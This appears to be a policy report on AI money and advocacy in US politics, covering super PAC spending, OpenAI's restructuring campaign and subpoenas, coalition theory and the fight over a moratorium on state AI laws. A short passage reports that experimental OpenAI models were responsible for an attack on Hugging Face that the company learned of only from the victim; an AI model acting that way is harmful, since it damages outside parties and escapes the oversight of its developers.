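Leading the Future's first target was Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The group announced its first candidate advertisements in December 2025 (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). One attacked Bores. The other supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and promoted American technology investment without mentioning AI directly.

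Most later advertisements were just as vague. One from the other side praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Such ads make sense for winning votes, but they let a candidate win with AI money without voters learning what the donors want.

Sledge calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could say it had defeated Bores, who wrote a state AI law, but the winner did not oppose regulation. Public First lost despite spending about $15 million to support Bores, compared with a little over $8 million on the other side.

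These figures and others from the campaign are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More than $37 million | Both networks, up to June 21 | Los Angeles Times |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $52.6 million | Both networks, seats unlikely to change party, up to late September | The New York Times |
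| $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, whole campaign | Tech Influence Watch, a tracker |
| More than $63 million and at least $54 million | Public First and Leading the Future, whole campaign | Bloomberg |

The last row adds up to $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker's total. Some of the difference is money that was not spent directly on House or Senate candidates. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Florida's race for governor, and Public First gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 53, who was running for Congress. Public First's figure is also its own count, and the group has a reason to count generously because it wants politicians to notice it.

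Estimates for the Bores race differ by less than $2 million, which may be due to rounding. Politico's figure of $50 million for the Brockmans almost certainly combines the $25 million they gave Leading the Future with $25 million for a super PAC supporting Trump, though it could be mistaken for the amount they had promised Leading the Future.

UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch story, puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries at $27.4 million. That leaves roughly $23 million for Public First, which therefore spent more than half of its primary money on one candidate who lost.

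Both networks mostly stayed out of close general elections. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

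### Why a winning record is poor evidence

Measured by wins, Leading the Future did better than its rival, Public First. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won when Bloomberg published its count, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

But Leading the Future had backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97% chance without its help and the other eight had a 40% chance. A committee that changed nothing would expect

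$$40 \times 0.97 + 8 \times 0.4 = 42$$

wins. Its actual record is therefore about what a committee with no effect could expect if it chose its candidates cautiously. Public First's lower rate may only mean that it entered harder races.

Close races are a better test, but there were too few of them. White's *Election results* lists 16 competitive general elections that attracted AI or cryptocurrency money. If every backed candidate had an even chance, a committee with no effect would average 8 wins and would often get 6 or 10 by luck. A committee that raised each candidate's chance by 5 percentage points would average 8.8 wins, so one election would not be enough to tell the two apart.

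Candidates' party mattered too. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, in a year when Democrats did very well. The Guardrails Alliance also has to be careful about claiming credit. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October the group began a campaign against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts. It spent at least $1 million opposing Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom Leading the Future supported, and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Both lost, but so did many other Republicans, and two races are a tiny sample.

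The term "safe seat" can be misleading here. New York's 12th district is safe for Democrats in November, but its primary was fiercely contested, so money spent there counts as safe-seat spending even though the outcome was in doubt. The New York Times noted that such seats often have intense contests within a party, according to Common Dreams. A committee that helps a candidate win the primary in a safe district may have an ally in Congress for decades.

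Donations to candidates who are certain to win can still bring influence, since the recipients will write the laws. All five members of a House Democratic commission on AI had received unusually large support from AI-linked donors, Common Dreams reported, citing The Lever. But that support doesn't all favor the same policies. Josh Gottheimer, one of the commission's leaders, had endorsements from both Leading the Future and Public First Action, and said in June that he was preparing a bill to require testing of the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Because both networks endorsed him, his victory can't count as evidence that both influence AI policy.

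Leading the Future may influence lawmakers more through fear than through gratitude. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told WIRED that the committee wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of working on AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). If attacking Bores persuaded 20 other legislators not to sponsor a bill, the committee would have got good value for $8 million, but the election results would not show that effect. Checking for it would mean comparing which legislators sponsored AI bills before and after June, especially those who could expect a difficult primary.

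Since the November election, the AI industry's money may no longer be what lawmakers fear most. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be much more afraid of those voters than of the industry's money. In October, Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

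Leading the Future's remaining hope may be blocking legislation. Hunt pointed out after the vote that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so 41 senators can stop a bill. That helps the group prevent new federal safety rules, but not achieve its main goal, a national law overriding state rules, which would also need 60 votes. While Congress does nothing, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force.

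The group also can't ensure that the candidates it supports will act in its interests, because the ban on coordination prevents it from trading advertisements for promises. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI. The group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican who won the governor's race and came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

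## Outside groups as watchdogs

A law that requires an AI developer to follow its own safety plan achieves little if nobody notices breaches. Regulators have small staffs and many companies to watch, so they often learn of breaches from others, such as employees, journalists or advocacy groups.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, argues that the US Congress was supervising federal agencies more efficiently than scholars who accused it of neglect had realised. Congress could use "police patrols", in which its own committees look through an agency's work for problems, but it usually preferred "fire alarms". It gave citizens and interest groups the right to see documents, attend hearings and go to court, then waited for them to complain. This left the work and expense of monitoring to the groups and let legislators spend their time on problems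 that bothered somebody.

When an outside group raises an alarm, a legislator still has to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that researchers knew a lot about the procedures Congress uses to control agencies but far less about why individual legislators decide to step in. Alarms may also be rarer in the states, which have passed most of the US laws on AI safety. Seifter (2018) found that state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state press follow them less closely.

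### How much reporting a rule needs

Suppose a company gains 10 by breaking a rule, and the penalty is 100. Groups notice and report 30% of breaches, and the regulator acts on half the complaints it gets. The expected penalty is

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 15$$

so breaking the rule does not pay. Now suppose that alliances with the company make groups less willing to complain, and reporting falls to 10%. The expected penalty drops to 5 and breaking the rule pays, although the law is the same and the regulator is as diligent as before. The break-even point is 20%. At 10% reporting, a regulator that acted on every single complaint would only bring the expected penalty up to 10, which is what the company gains.

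Several watchdogs are more likely to report a breach than one. If three groups each independently report 11% of breaches, the chance that at least one reports a given breach is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. If a company wins over two of the groups, the reporting rate falls to 11%, which is too low to deter it.

An alliance can also improve reporting by giving a group inside access. If access lets the group notice 60% of breaches instead of 30%, the public is better off as long as the group reports more than half of what it finds. The case for invited evaluators such as METR depends on this tradeoff.

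Fines can be too small for outside groups' complaints to deter developers much. If these groups report 30% of violations and the regulator acts on half the complaints, the maximum $3 million fine under Illinois's SB 315 has an expected cost of $450,000. A developer could easily save more than that by skipping a round of safety tests. In such cases, complaints deter developers mainly through bad publicity, which comes whether or not the regulator acts.

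### Giving the watchdog a formal role

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite wanted outside groups to do more than raise alarms. They began by noting that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, so that the inspector overlooks a small lapse and the company fixes it without a lawsuit. But the same familiarity makes it easier for the company to corrupt or capture the regulator. The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, rotate staff and have each agency oversee several industries, though these also destroy the cooperation.

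Their solution was to add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, join negotiations between the regulator and the company, and be able to prosecute the company if the regulator would not. The regulator could still be flexible, but could not quietly let the company off.

The company could capture the group too. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role, so that a group that became too lenient would risk losing it. They also concluded, to their own surprise, that some capture is desirable. A regulator who has come to sympathise with a company may enforce less strictly and still get better results.

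*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their work, argued that they underestimated the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups". The AI cases give that objection some support. OpenAI's lawyers created a child-safety coalition and launched it with 14 member organisations in about ten weeks. A company that can do that could also set up a friendly group to compete for the role of watchdog.

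No AI law described so far closely resembles the three-party model. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 1119 give advocacy groups no formal role in enforcement. The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring shows what groups can achieve without any of the three powers.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, with a cap on investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed to put the business in a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

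The public could not vote on OpenAI's recapitalization or easily challenge it in court. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in this case were "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities with assets in that state. Critics therefore had to persuade two officials, Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California.

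Two coalitions tried to influence OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025. One, now called EyesOnOpenAI, brought together more than 50 nonprofits, unions and foundations, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, to petition California Attorney General Rob Bonta. It was mainly concerned with money. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* asks Bonta to calculate the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and to direct OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the coalition did not oppose every conversion to a for-profit.

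The second coalition, Not For Private Gain, cared most about control. It consisted of former OpenAI employees, legal experts and nonprofit representatives, including Nathan Calvin of Encode. In *An Open Letter* (2025), the coalition asked both attorneys general to stop control of AGI passing from a charity to a business.

These aims were hard to combine. A charity that took its money and left OpenAI would be independent but have no say over the company's models. If it stayed in charge, its directors would be responsible for a business whose success also determined the charity's wealth.

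OpenAI announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain (2025) said this might be "a step in the right direction" but asked for details. Blackwell still wanted the assets in a separate public trust. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

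The attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object to the revised plan, subject to 20 conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires annual public reports, quarterly meetings with senior executives, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control.

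Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with both the old structure and OpenAI's first plan.

| | Structure from 2019 | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
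| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus rights to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 conditions |

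The coalition called this a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both judgments are fair, since the critics gained a lot compared with that plan but lost a lot compared with 2019. OpenAI benefited because its extreme opening plan made the final deal look like a concession.

### How much the groups changed

The groups deserve some of the credit, though less than they sometimes claim. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) describes itself as "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate. But Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that he was already investigating when the coalition filed its petition. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 in response to press reports of the plan.

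OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to keep the nonprofit in charge. According to Not For Private Gain, the Financial Times reported in February 2025, two months before either letter, that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover bid by Elon Musk. But in its May announcement, OpenAI credited civic leaders as well as the two attorneys general. The groups' clearest contribution was probably to supply arguments. Officials were already negotiating, and two sets of detailed objections gave them specific things to ask for and made a weak settlement more embarrassing.

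Bonta also had interests that the groups did not share. He announced that he had secured OpenAI's commitment to "remain right here in California" (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue. A state that fears losing a large employer is in a weaker bargaining position than a charity regulator should be.

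EyesOnOpenAI got neither of its main demands. The assets stayed with a foundation whose board is nearly the same as the company's. "They're tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. When nonprofit health insurers became businesses in the 1990s, California made them permanently set aside their charitable assets for the public.

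The coalition also did not get a public valuation. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, so *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) overstates the case in saying that no independent appraiser confirmed that the foundation received fair value. But Delaware's announcement does not report what Moelis concluded, and California's memorandum relies on OpenAI's own representation that the terms were fair to the nonprofit. The public still cannot check whether a 26% stake was a good price for giving up everything above the profit cap.

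Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Its board did dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days after staff and investors revolted, which seems to support Weissman's claim.

Since the deal, OpenAI has met at least one of the conditions that critics were watching. It had a year to find a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and in September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, calls this the bare minimum, with only two of 11 directors serving solely on the nonprofit's board. The review also calls the appointment last-minute, but OpenAI made it about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano's background also fits Not For Private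 Gain's request for a director with relevant expertise.

In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing evidence from the trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His office later confirmed, in reply to a public records request, that it was investigating the company. The coalition also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's planned share offering, or attach conditions to it, until the company had disclosed the risks of its structure.

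Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the foundation as a defendant alongside the company. It relies on the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so a win would not settle the coalition's complaints about charitable assets. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

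Hugging Face, not an advocacy group or the Safety and Security Committee, raised the alarm in July. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, days after it began. The models responsible were experimental, so the committee's power to halt a release would not have stopped them. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, which could have helped if its members had known what was happening in the tests.

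### The subpoenas

A company can also reduce reporting by making criticism more expensive. In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to subpoena documents from nonprofits that opposed its restructuring. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, and it can reach people who are not parties to a case. The targets included Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and the Midas Project, which later investigated Build American AI's contractors.

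OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor was paying for the opposition. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard that OpenAI wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", and to know whether those backers held shares in competitors worth billions of dollars. It was reasonable to ask this about Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI made that argument publicly.

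The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, said the group respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed. Some of OpenAI's evidence was thin. OpenAI suspected a link between CANI and Musk because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the owners, an elderly couple, said the street used to be called Tesla Street.

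OpenAI's transparency argument also doesn't explain how much it asked for. Calvin wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home, and that it sought his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring. A list of Encode's donors would have answered O'Leary's question. From messages with legislators and allies, OpenAI would mostly have learned how its opponents were campaigning for a law that would regulate it. A subpoena also gives information to the company rather than to the public, which transparency is supposed to inform.

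Calvin said that he objected to the request, and that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's approach to gathering evidence in the Musk case more generally. That criticism was not a ruling on whether Encode had to name its funders. A small group pays for a lawyer whether or not it has to name them, and a director who has been through this once may hesitate to sign the next petition. In the deterrence example, if one critic in three stopped speaking up, reporting would fall from 30% to 20%, the point at which breaking the rule costs the company nothing on average.

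The tactic also seems to have partly backfired. Calvin's posts drew far more attention to Encode than its brief had. When Musk's case went to trial in 2026, OpenAI's own messages became public, and EyesOnOpenAI quoted them to Bonta. They included texts between Altman and Microsoft executives that, in the coalition's view, raised doubts about whether OpenAI's board was independent.

### Protesters and negotiators

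Some groups sign agreements with AI companies while others denounce the companies. The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the influence that uncompromising activists have on moderate ones in the same movement. It can be positive, if radicals make moderates look reasonable, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

Herbert Haines introduced the idea in a 1984 study of how civil rights groups raised money, and expanded it into a book in 1988. He tracked outside donations between 1952 and 1970 to seven organisations, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Moderate groups' income rose from 1957 onwards, and the movement's total income rose sharply in the 1960s. Donations to the most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise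 more money.

The data are weak because 46% of the income figures were estimates or missing, as Morgan (1990) noted in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. The timing is also a problem, since the moderates' income began to rise three years before SNCC existed. White donors may simply have become more sympathetic to civil rights.

Experiments can separate these explanations. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two, with 1,116 and 1,656 Americans. Participants first read about an activist group whose demands and methods the researchers varied at random. In the animal rights version, its members either marched peacefully or used tactics such as blocking traffic and throwing blood on delivery trucks. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

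| | Support for the moderate group after reading about peaceful methods | After reading about radical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the range to about the 56th percentile. The radical methods reduced support for the group that used them by much more. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell by almost a full point, about four times what the moderates gained. Only methods, not demands, made a reliable difference to support for the moderates.

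A larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, tested four kinds of protest on 8,001 French citizens and found no such benefit. Its abstract reports that extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, without increasing support for a more moderate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two smaller experiments in Britain and the United States. Any positive effect on public opinion is small and does not appear everywhere.

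This is evidence against a theory that negotiators in AI policy might find comforting, that critics who demand more make them look sensible. The groups that attacked Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI demanded more than Common Sense did but used the same methods, such as writing letters and testifying, and in the experiments stronger demands alone did almost nothing. The groups did persuade legislators to write a stricter law.

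Pressure on officials is therefore the better reason for negotiators to want outside critics. In the bargaining model of the California ballot fight, raising Common Sense's chance of winning moved the whole range of possible deals towards stricter rules. Critics who can raise that chance help a negotiator even if the public dislikes those critics. In Haines's account, too, officials facing a racial crisis chose moderate demands for integrated schools and voting rights over radical ones. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) describe a similar pattern in the US labour movement, where employers and politicians would discuss the eight-hour day only after more radical socialist unions had mobilised.

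The benefit could weaken or even reverse if opponents persuade people that the negotiators and the radicals are the same, a possibility that Simpson and colleagues suggested but did not test. OpenAI's claim that its critics were fronts for Musk would have had this effect if people had believed it, and so would the fake "John Doomer" account. A group that negotiates with AI companies therefore has good reason to say publicly which methods it rejects, but much less reason to criticise other groups for asking for more.

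## What holds an alliance together and what breaks it

Members of a coalition have to work together, whereas a negotiator can benefit from protesters without speaking to them. Coalition members share credit, pay for a joint campaign and appear in public beside allies they may dislike. Political scientists have studied why groups put up with this, mostly in fields far from AI.

Marie Hojnacki, in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (1997), combined interviews with a statistical model of which groups joined coalitions. Joining looked worthwhile to groups that faced strong organised opposition or saw a potential ally as essential to winning. It also suited groups whose members join to support a cause rather than for material benefit. The drawbacks probably outweighed the benefits when a group had only a narrow interest in the issue or its potential allies had little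 to contribute. One drawback is a weaker identity, since donors and legislators have little reason to notice a group that always appears as one name among fifty.

When groups with wide interests form a coalition, a narrow shared goal helps hold it together, because each extra demand gives some member a reason to leave. This is compatible with Hojnacki's finding about narrow interests, which concerns whether a group joins at all. A group that cares about one clause in a bill can lobby for it alone.

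An alliance needs more than a shared goal to hold together. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. Common interests and a common way of presenting the issue were necessary, but representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources and make believable promises to deliver those resources and settle inevitable conflicts. Clear rules about who decides and who pays are an obvious way to do this. The Seattle coalitions formed around a single event, so they are a weaker guide to alliances that have to survive years of lobbying.

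Groups may also need different allies at different times. Hula's *Lobbying Together* (1999), based on 130 interviews with lobbyists and group leaders in transportation, education and civil rights, examines how the use of coalitions varies with the stage of the policy process. A group might want many allies to block a bill but prefer to work alone while legislators are writing one.

Some members of an alliance let others do the work. Hojnacki argued in a later article, *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances*, that a group may still do its share to earn a reputation that attracts future allies, but only if its current allies can easily see what it does. In AI policy, a phone call to a senator's office is much harder to verify than a signature on a public letter.

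### A company and two groups

Game theory shows why even a profitable alliance can break up. Suppose an AI company and two advocacy groups are deciding whether to campaign together for a law. The company and either one of the groups could win benefits worth 60 points, the two groups without the company could win 30, and all three together could win 80. Anyone acting alone would win nothing.

If the company gets 45 of the 80 points and each group gets 17.5, no member has a reason to leave. The company and one group together have 62.5, more than the 60 they could win by dropping the other group. The two groups together have 35, more than the 30 they could win without the company. Game theorists call the set of all such stable divisions the core.

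The company does well here because it can threaten to replace either group. Neither group can get more than 20, since the other two parties could win 60 without it. That leaves the company with at least 40.

If the two groups could win 50 points by themselves, they would need at least 50 between them to stay. But each can still get at most 20, so no division is stable. If the company took 30 and each group 25, for example, the company and one group would have 55 between them and could get 60 by dropping the other. If they did, and the company took 35 and its partner 25, the excluded group could offer the other group 27 of the 50 points that the groups can win together, and keep 23. The company would then have nothing, and a strong reason to make one of the groups a new offer.

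If *g* is what the groups can win without the company, the three pairs together need 60 + 60 + *g*. Adding up what the pairs get counts everyone's share twice, so a stable division exists only if

$$60 + 60 + g \le 2 \times 80$$

which means that *g* must be 40 or less. Groups that can do well without a company have more leverage over it, but they are harder to keep in an alliance with it.

The groups could stop the company from playing them off against each other by promising to negotiate only as a pair. Suppose they could win 30 points without the company, and the two sides evenly split the extra 50 points from working together. The groups would get 55, or 27.5 each, instead of 17.5. But the company would get only 25, so it could do better by offering one group 32 to sign alone and keeping 28. That group would gain 4.5 points by breaking its promise, so each group needs a reason to keep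 the promise that is worth more than that. A reputation for keeping promises could be such a reason.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media left the other child-safety groups out of their deal, and may have overestimated what they could win without those groups. The model assumes the parties already know what each coalition could win, but in real campaigns they often find out by trying. It also assumes the parties can divide the benefits freely, but a group that thinks a bill is dangerous may refuse any share.

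### Leaving the Partnership on AI

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when an organisation lets them down. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A believable threat to leave makes complaints harder to ignore. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most and are most likely to improve the organisation leave first. By this reasoning, leaving should have the most force when the organisation needs the member, can't easily replace it and has to explain the departure to others.

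The Partnership on AI is a good test case because technology companies founded it and critics joined it. The founders, which included Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, set it up in September 2016 to agree on good practice. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them nonprofits, civic groups or human rights groups (VentureBeat, 2020).

Partnership on AI's 2019 revenue was about $8.1 million, according to its *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020). The letter thanks both philanthropic funders and members but does not give each donor's share. DeepMind paid for one of the organisation's fellowships. Partnership on AI promised that its members would contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. However, it rarely revealed which members had worked on a policy paper, so outsiders usually couldn't tell whether companies or their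 critics had shaped it.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in about 2019, hoping to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and warning that ethical principles could only be a first step. It resigned in October 2020, complaining in its letter that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

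Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. This was predictable because its members included the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology.

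Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said companies had made some incremental changes because of their membership, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge. Lyons also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved, so outsiders could not check whether the Partnership had influenced those companies.

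Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to the police in June 2020, during huge protests over racial justice. This was much closer to what Access Now wanted than anything the Partnership had produced. The timing suggests that outside pressure had more effect than dialogue within the Partnership, though conversations with critics might have made the companies more willing to act.

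Access Now's departure put little pressure on the Partnership by Hirschman's logic, because Access Now was one of more than 50 nonprofits and the companies could still point to a long list of respected members. If the other supporters of a facial recognition ban had left on the same day, the Partnership would have had much more trouble presenting itself as a meeting place for companies and their critics. But leaving freed Access Now from having to defend its membership while it campaigned.

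The Partnership survived, and in 2023 it published *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary framework for AI-generated images, audio and video. OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC were among the first supporters. Access Now's complaint applies to this work too, since companies face no penalty for ignoring a voluntary framework they have signed.

### The coalition against a ban on state AI laws

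The broadest alliance in US AI policy formed to stop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. Many opponents noticed the moratorium only after the vote. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

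The Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals all opposed the plan for a moratorium on state AI regulation, The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). So did 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement about the efforts of Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

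They had very different reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to protect a child-safety law that the state had just passed. Others worried about jobs, deepfakes or states' rights. Joe Allen, who works with the populist commentator Steve Bannon, considers it blasphemous to build a mind greater than the human one. Roger McNamee, an investor who criticises the AI industry, told Woolf that nothing based on applying statistics to stored data could threaten humanity's existence, although many safety advocates fear that AI could.

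A single negative goal suited the moratorium's opponents because they only had to agree that one provision should go. They did not have to say what the states should do with the power they kept. Agreeing on a whole bill would have been harder. Suppose five groups each accept 90% of the clauses that might appear in an AI law, and their objections are unrelated. All five would accept a given clause 59% of the time, and they would accept every clause in only about one of every 200 ten-clause bills.

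The goal also posed little risk to members' reputations, since a union could oppose the moratorium without endorsing Bannon's views on anything else. But *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, a post by a safety advocate on the forum LessWrong, observed that the opposition that finally defeated the measure had almost nothing to do with the risks that most worried the advocate. The post gives safety groups reason to doubt that the vote showed support for their wider agenda.

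Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter, nearly split the coalition by negotiating a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including those on children's online safety. But the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Companies could therefore have challenged the child-safety laws that the compromise seemed to protect.

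Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and she abandoned the deal. She and Cantwell then proposed removing the whole moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Dangerous A.I. Moratorium Struck Down* described this as a narrow escape, which reflects the coalition's strength better than the vote does. Republicans had 53 seats and the Democrats were united against the moratorium, so four Republican rebels were enough to remove it. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, and Blackburn was the fourth. Others might have joined them even without her, but once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, senators had little reason to be seen defending it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, the only senator who did not, opposed the wider budget bill.

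Supporters of preemption kept trying, and some of their later proposals offered one part of the coalition something it wanted.

| Date | Proposal | Whom it might have won over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five-year moratorium with a conditional exemption for child-safety laws | Child-safety groups | Blackburn withdrew her support |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill, with no strong federal rules in return | Almost nobody | House leaders gave up |
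| March 2026 | White House framework covering child safety, electricity costs and intellectual property | Child-safety groups and Republicans wary of AI | Blackburn welcomed it; some Democrats did not |
| June 2026 | Three-year freeze on state laws about developing models, plus federal audits | AI safety groups | Unions and consumer groups rejected it |
| November 2026 | Federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place | Most of the coalition | Sponsors had not released the full text by November 29 |

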